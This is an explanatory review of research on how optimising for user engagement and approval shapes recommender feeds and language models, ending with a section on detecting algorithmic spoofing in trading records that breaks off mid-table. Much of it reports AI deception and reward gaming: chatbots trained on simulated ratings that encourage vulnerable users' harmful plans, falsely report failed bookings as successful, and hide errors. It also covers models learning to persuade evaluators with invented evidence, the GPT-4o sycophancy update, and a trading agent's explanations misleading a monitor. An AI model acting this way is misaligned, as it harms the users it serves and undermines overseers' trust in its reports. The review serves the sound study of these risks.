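An assistant judged by a user's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence that user. The paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek who wants above all to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him to become a poet, which would change what he wants, and then keep him in that life while he is miserable.

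If a recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, most people would side with the earlier Bob, who never wanted to see such videos. But the same numbers could describe someone who puts up with a few dull lessons and comes to love a subject, and most people would side with that person's later self. So no formula that uses only those numbers can get both cases right.

The paper's examples are small and artificial, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. Its formalism also can't directly express people's preferences about how their own preferences should change, which Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn.

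### What engagement ranking does on a real feed

On deployed platforms, researchers compare feeds and ask people questions, because they can't read users' preferences directly, as they can in a simulator. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

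Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replies and retweets. These are some of its effects compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the reader's political opponents or to their own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
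| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The last row shows that users were less keen on the political tweets the algorithm selected than on those in the chronological feed. Of the results in the table, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the algorithm simply gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues contrast it with Twitter's own trials, in which the algorithm led people to spend more time on the platform.

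Milli and colleagues also reranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but hardly any change in hostility towards the other side. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore reinforce the views they already hold.

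People gave all these ratings right after reading each tweet. The ratings show that the algorithm selected tweets that made people feel worse about their opponents at that moment, but not whether the feeling lasted.

### Do the effects last?

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggested that recommender systems don't change what users want and believe. Researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

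Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason. In 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The sample of 4,965 people, a figure reported by Nature Asia, included previous users of each feed. Turning the algorithm off changed opinions very little, as in the Meta experiments, but turning it on did change them.

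*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, as quoted in a blog post, found that users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, reports no effect on which party people identified with.

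The algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so their feeds could not return to what they would have been without it. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. This lasting effect resembles the arrow from recommendation to later interests in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, though a list of followed accounts can preserve an effect even if the person's tastes have changed.

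In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether different rankings could reduce polarisation. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over about six months around the 2024 US election. Some feeds promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. One added news from credible sources. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

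Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is small, but in recent decades the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year. The effect might have been larger if the extension had also worked on phones.

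Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. The increase on X is hard to reconcile with the idea that a platform has to divide people to keep them there. If X's ranking already maximized the time users spent on the platform, an outside team trying to reduce hostility should not have been able to increase it.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

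Audits differ on whether YouTube leads viewers step by step to extreme videos, as critics have long suspected. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users. Another, of recommendations among 800 political channels, found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones. Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of a later audit, says in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they do now. Milli and colleagues point to studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

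Most of these audits record what the system offers or what people watch, not what people come to believe. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs directly in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and gave some participants increasingly partisan recommendations. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. Liu and colleagues detected no polarising effect.

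This is good evidence against large, immediate effects on opinion. It is much weaker evidence about influence that builds up over months, which only long-horizon training would reward. The seven-week experiment on X did find changes, though on a different platform and with a different kind of content.

In experiments where rankings updated as participants made choices, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) compared a neutral ranking with one that was both personalised and driven by engagement. The combination made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme content. Because the researchers changed both features together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

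### Why the field experiments don't show exploitation

These studies measure how a ranking affects users, but none shows that training selected the ranking because it changed users, which is what exploiting influence would mean. An algorithm that predicts replies will favour angry tweets if they get replies, whether or not readers are angrier the next day. The hostility that Milli and colleagues measured could be a side effect of matching tweets to people's reactions.

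Exploitation is still possible on these platforms. Milli and colleagues note that companies run trials to find the algorithms that keep users coming back, and these trials could lead companies to choose an algorithm that changes users in profitable ways. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and others have worked on long-horizon RL for recommendation, with significant performance gains. Those gains could have come from matching recommendations to users better or from changing the users.

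Only the platforms could easily test whether long-horizon training leads recommenders to exploit shifts in users' preferences. They would need to train one recommender on immediate clicks and another on engagement over several months, give them to similar groups of users, and compare how the groups changed. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to reorder a feed, but they can't change how the platform trained its algorithm.

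### Users who steer the algorithm

Users also influence recommenders. A recommender's estimate of someone's tastes is a belief in the sense used here, and users who know that their clicks affect it can choose what to click in order to shape it. Someone who enjoys an occasional cooking video might skip one that looks good to keep their feed from filling up with cooking videos. The skip reflects what they want to see next month, so it is misleading evidence of what they like today.

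There is less direct evidence on how often people do this than on how feeds affect people, but some evidence suggests that users adapt. Stray and colleagues cite research in which users took about three months to adjust to platform changes, longer than many experiments last. Milli and colleagues, citing work on strategic users, suggest that people may have learned to write the kind of posts that engagement ranking promotes. If so, chronological feeds also contain more of those posts, and comparing them with engagement-ranked feeds understates the algorithm's effect.

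Strategic clicking also complicates the method that Carroll and colleagues propose, because their network infers preferences from choices. If users began skipping things they liked, the network could wrongly infer that their tastes had changed. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed link between preferences and choices was somewhat wrong, and errors in predicting choices gave some warning of the problem. The simulation did not test users who were trying to steer the system.

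Ashton and Franklin suggest letting users influence the recommender's beliefs more directly. The recommender could show users its estimate of their tastes, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and let them say whether it is right. A user who had watched three of these musicals with a visiting aunt could then correct the estimate instead of avoiding musicals for a month.

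## What language models learn when trained on approval

Developers of recommender systems have to infer from clicks whether users are satisfied, but chatbot developers can ask. They collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, votes on which of two answers is better, and judgements from paid raters. People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then use RL to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

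The reward depends on whether people think an answer is good. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and raters approve a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Then

approval rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raters then approve 70% of its answers overall. The model could raise this to 78% by answering 76% of questions correctly. It could also reach 78%, and earn the same reward, with no gain in accuracy if its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them.

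Many requests have no correct answer, and people may then approve of a reply because it supports what they already think or want. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

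| Conversation | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and will be happier in the short term after doing so | To leave out the risks |
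| Politics | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Each round of training went like this:

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users, drawing on a pool of about 128,000 opening situations.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
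3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation made replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely.

The chatbot behaved well at the start, except that it gave some bad advice and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering selling the pharmacy's medication to buy more. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

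These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot didn't need a long horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful.

Influence on beliefs matters more in some of these conversations than in others. The booking user gives a good rating because they falsely believe the ticket is booked. The therapy user already wants encouragement and rewards the chatbot for giving it, whether or not the user's beliefs change.

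### Singling out vulnerable users

Many real people would give a chatbot a bad rating for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw notes on each user that described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

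Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the two groups apart earned it the most reward, because the gameable users approved of this encouragement and the other 98% would not have.

The chatbot also learned to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In another experiment, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

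In a further test, gameable users and other users started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. The reasoning is weak evidence of what produced the replies, because the researchers repeatedly pressed the model for its motives in the prompt, and a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

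### How averages hide the problem

Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a chatbot harms all of them and nobody else. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find two harmful ones on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. If the gameable users' ratings rise from 3 to 9 out of 10, the average rating across all users rises by only 0.12, which the developer will see as an improvement.

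Standard tests can miss the behaviour entirely if their questions lack the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Chatbots trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original model.

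### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing published safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

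They also used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

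In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

### Competing for an audience

A message can also earn approval by being preferred to a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles to work from, and instructed them to stay faithful to these sources.

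For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members, who each gave their thoughts and chose a message. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trained only on the message that most of them chose. In the text-feedback method, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new sources per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales and for invented numbers in the other two tasks. These are the results for the text-feedback method:

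| Task and model | Share of choices won against the original | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
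| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The study's best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The trained Qwen model won 57.5% of choices instead of half, while its disinformation rose from a low base of about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That rise is unlikely to be chance, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts still contained no invented numbers. The smaller increase for Qwen's sales pitches, from about nine to 13, could easily be chance.

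The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The sales gain is from rejection fine-tuning, after which Llama won 56.3% of choices and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes is also Llama's, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language reported with it are Qwen's. The social media figures all come from the same model and training method.

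"Disinformation" here means any number in the model's output that doesn't appear in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This definition would also count a correct number that wasn't in the source, and would miss a false claim without numbers.

Social media posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became more common too, rising from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen and from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama. Populist language in the election statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

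### How well do simulated audiences stand in for people?

The audience members in the main experiment had short biographies, some based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more than half of the choices. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but on average disinformation in the election statements did not change and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. The side effects of training depended partly on how the researchers described the audience.

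El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair written by Llama before training and the other after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people. However, they treated repeated judgements of the same 49 pairs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

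It is much weaker evidence that misrepresentation persuaded anyone. At the rate in the table, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have contained misrepresentation, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better writing. Real buyers can also check facts and leave bad reviews, while the simulated ones knew only what was in the messages. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

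Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that a simulation doesn't have to represent most people, since the chatbot learned to target a group as small as 2% of users. The experiments show that a model can find and exploit users who give this kind of feedback, but nobody has measured how many real users would give it.

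### Wrong answers that convince human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested trained models on people in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people checking code tend to write a few simple tests.

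The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements. Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often:

| Task and training reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
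| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to a change in which questions it missed. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

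The original question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator could easily see its mistake.

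### A fault in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. It cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the question-answering model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passage at all. When they reran the original set-up, the question-answering model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

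In the approval formula, p was stuck near 50%, so the model could gain more approval only by being more convincing. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the evaluators' information on purpose, because real evaluators also have too little time and information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention this and that any real developer would try to avoid such limits.

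They then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using the full passages and a newer model prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

The critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problems. The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. But they give little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect when a model can earn approval by being right.

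### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from users rather than paid raters has already gone wrong in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

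In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed itself for having "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later account, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

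OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. Approval was therefore used both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model.

This is better evidence about deployed systems than any simulation, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, but did not promise to stop using the ratings. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, argued in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands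 all the ways it can go wrong.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

The usual explanation, set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that the reward model learns from human ratings to score agreement highly, and RL then makes the chatbot agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are more common among the starting model's highest-scoring replies than among its replies overall. For example, if 30% of a model's replies to a false claim agree with it but 60% of its highest-scoring replies do, training towards high scores will increase agreement. To prevent this, the paper proposes considering only models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model and choosing the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result.

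Human ratings favour agreement less than this explanation might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. On such claims, people in the third collection, whose designers recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

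Developers can also introduce the problem when they replace human raters with a model that grades answers by written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values likely to encourage inappropriate agreement. For each value, they trained two versions of a small Llama model, one with criteria that promoted the value and one with criteria that promoted its opposite. The version trained to promote the value showed more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, with an average of 39.9% compared with 36.9%. Twenty values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

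A stronger objection is that models are already sycophantic before anyone trains them on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models at different stages of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

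These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues, they did not get repeated rounds of feedback on their latest replies, so the results don't rule out larger effects from that kind of training. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models had written many of the example answers. If preference training had made those larger models sycophantic, the smaller ones could have learned sycophancy by imitating them.

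Some sycophancy may be a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt contains, rather than an attempt to win the user's approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also shift towards a claim when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Adding a profile of someone else made little difference.

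Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. So the models were already responding to cues about how a user would take a correction. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned this from approval or from imitating people, who also tend to avoid arguing with those who won't listen.

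## Finding manipulation in records of behaviour

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the agent's reward and could retrain the agent under other conditions. But a regulator usually has to judge a trading program from a log of its orders, cancellations and trades. Spoofing is a good test of how much a regulator can learn from such a log, because markets keep detailed records, the law defines the offence, and prosecutors have proved it in court.

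### Spoofing and intent in US law

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In its guidance, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) interprets this as requiring intent "beyond recklessness". Recklessness alone is not enough, and cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing.

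The test is otherwise strict. The CFTC does not have to show that the trader meant to mislead anyone, a single instance can be enough, and a partly filled order can still count. The provision also prohibits disrupting a market's closing period, and recklessness is enough for that offence.

The case of Michael Coscia, a futures trader, shows how a log can help to prove intent. In 2011, Coscia used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. They made $1.4 million in about ten weeks. A jury convicted Coscia, who received a three-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, lists these figures among the evidence:

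| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of Coscia's small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91–264% for other traders |

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so frequent cancellation is weak evidence of manipulation. The contrast between the large and small orders was stronger evidence. An exchange's compliance director testified that traders normally place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at the same rate.

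The prosecution also had evidence from outside the order logs. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy", and that the programs were designed to avoid filling the large orders. The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but the evidence as a whole allowed the jury to infer Coscia's intent in placing the orders.

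### When nobody intended it

An algorithm trained on profit could leave a similar log without the testimony. Its designers might never have thought about decoys, and could truthfully say they had rewarded only profit. Looking for an intention inside the algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. García Arenas's simulated market maker sometimes does better when its misleading order fills, so an intention to cancel could not explain why it places the order.

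Byrd points out that an agent that inadvertently learns to spoof may not break current law, because reckless trading does not count as spoofing, and proposes written best practices to prevent such accidental spoofing. Mizuta reports a similar argument by the legal scholar Scopino, that people who build a trading program without intending to manipulate the market may escape responsibility for what it does. After OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction, the lawyer Joseph Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime.

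It is still an open question whether and how the CFTC's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for others. The agency scheduled a panel on this for 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). A prosecutor would presumably have a better case against a firm that had seen the pattern in its program's orders and kept the program running, since the firm could no longer call the later orders an accident.

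### Supervising the firm

Other rules put duties on the firm that runs an algorithm, and a firm can breach these without intending to spoof. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains that EU firms must test their algorithms to avoid disorderly markets and abusive practices. Firms must test again after any material change, and the briefing says that retraining a machine-learning component may require this. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

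A firm remains responsible for algorithms it buys, and supervisors must be able to trace abusive conduct to a particular strategy. ESMA (2026) describes its briefing as non-binding, but the requirements it explains are law.

US rules require brokers to check orders before they reach the market and to supervise trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, applies its existing rules to generative AI. FINRA also suggests that firms test trading code independently of the people who develop it.

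A test covers only the version of the algorithm that the firm tested. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that one-time validation doesn't suit systems that keep learning. They propose continuous checks by the firm, regulators and independent auditors. The choice of test market matters too, because a replay of recorded prices can reveal suspicious orders but not any gain from moving the price.

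### Turning orders into alerts

Supervision of this kind depends on recognising abusive trading in the records. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) notes that it is unclear how spoofing differs quantitatively from legitimate strategies. The simplest detectors are hand-written rules. One of the rules in TradeGauntlet raises an alert if all of these are true:

- a trader placed an unusually large order close to the best price;
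- the trader then bought or sold on the opposite side;
- the trader cancelled the large order soon afterwards;
- hardly any of the large order had filled.

Such a rule needs the sequence of events as well as the totals. Suppose a trader places a large sell order, buys 10 shares and then cancels the sell order. The sell order could have helped the trader buy cheaply. If the trader had bought the shares before placing and cancelling the sell order, the day's totals would be the same, but the sell order could not have affected the purchase. The time between events also matters, because a cancellation one second after the purchase fits spoofing better than one an hour later, when news may have changed the asset's value.

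Learned detectors infer such patterns from examples. Byrd's examples came from a simulation. Real ones are harder to get because few cases reach court. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) therefore uses weak supervision, training on approximate labels instead of confirmed cases. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said that the agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

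*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, could recognise manipulation in simulated trading records. The models saw short extracts and were asked whether a marked entry was part of a manipulative pattern. In one example, the marked entry was a cancelled offer to sell 1,856 shares. The same trader had cancelled seven large orders within nine records, while its two filled orders were for about 50 shares each. All four models recognised this as spoofing. Overall, though, a conventional detector trained on labelled examples outperformed them with the same evidence.

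A trading agent's explanation of its orders can mislead a monitor. In another of their tests, models judged whether orders complied with the simulation's trading rules. Claude Fable wrongly accepted more orders when it could read the trading agent's reasons for them. Telling it to check the rules explicitly reduced the error.

### Who placed the order?

Public market data generally show orders without saying who placed them. In Coscia's case, an outsider would have seen a small order fill on one side of the market and some large orders disappear on the other, with nothing to show that they came from the same trader. The exchange could link the orders to Coscia, so its staff could calculate separate fill rates for his large and small orders.

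Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts and, according to Byrd, contained evidence of widespread spoofing to manipulate prices. Do and Putniņš (2023) studied prosecuted cases, which provide better labels than simulations or guesses. But these are the cases that the authorities noticed and could prove, so a detector that learns from them may work best on equally blatant manipulation.

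Names that hint at a trader's role can also inflate a detector's scores. When Luo and colleagues replaced such names with neutral ones, the models' F1 scores fell by 8–18 percentage points. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases caught. The neutral names still showed which orders came from the same trader, so the models had been relying partly on the hints instead of the trading.

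Detecting schemes that involve several participants requires linking even more records. Li and colleagues' language-model agents acted out a pump-and-dump, which the researchers could reconstruct only by connecting private messages, public posts, trades and balances over time. A program that judged each transaction separately was unlikely to detect the scheme, because launching, buying and selling a token can each be legitimate.

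### Two Claude models with legitimate tasks

Brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders. Nandi and colleagues tested how such agents trade when nobody asks them to manipulate anything. They ran 1,680 sessions in a simulated order book, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to buy 40 lots at low cost in half the sessions and act as a market maker in the rest. In each session, it chose its orders once a minute for 12 minutes.

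The buying task produced no alerts. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, in which a trader's new order trades with one of its own waiting orders. None was for spoofing. Self-matching can be a form of wash trading, but a trader that quotes on both sides can also do it by mistake. These are the market-making sessions in which the researchers let all the models' orders through, apart from a limit on inventory:

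| Model | Instructions | Sessions with a self-match |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task only | 10 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Task and a one-sentence reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 |
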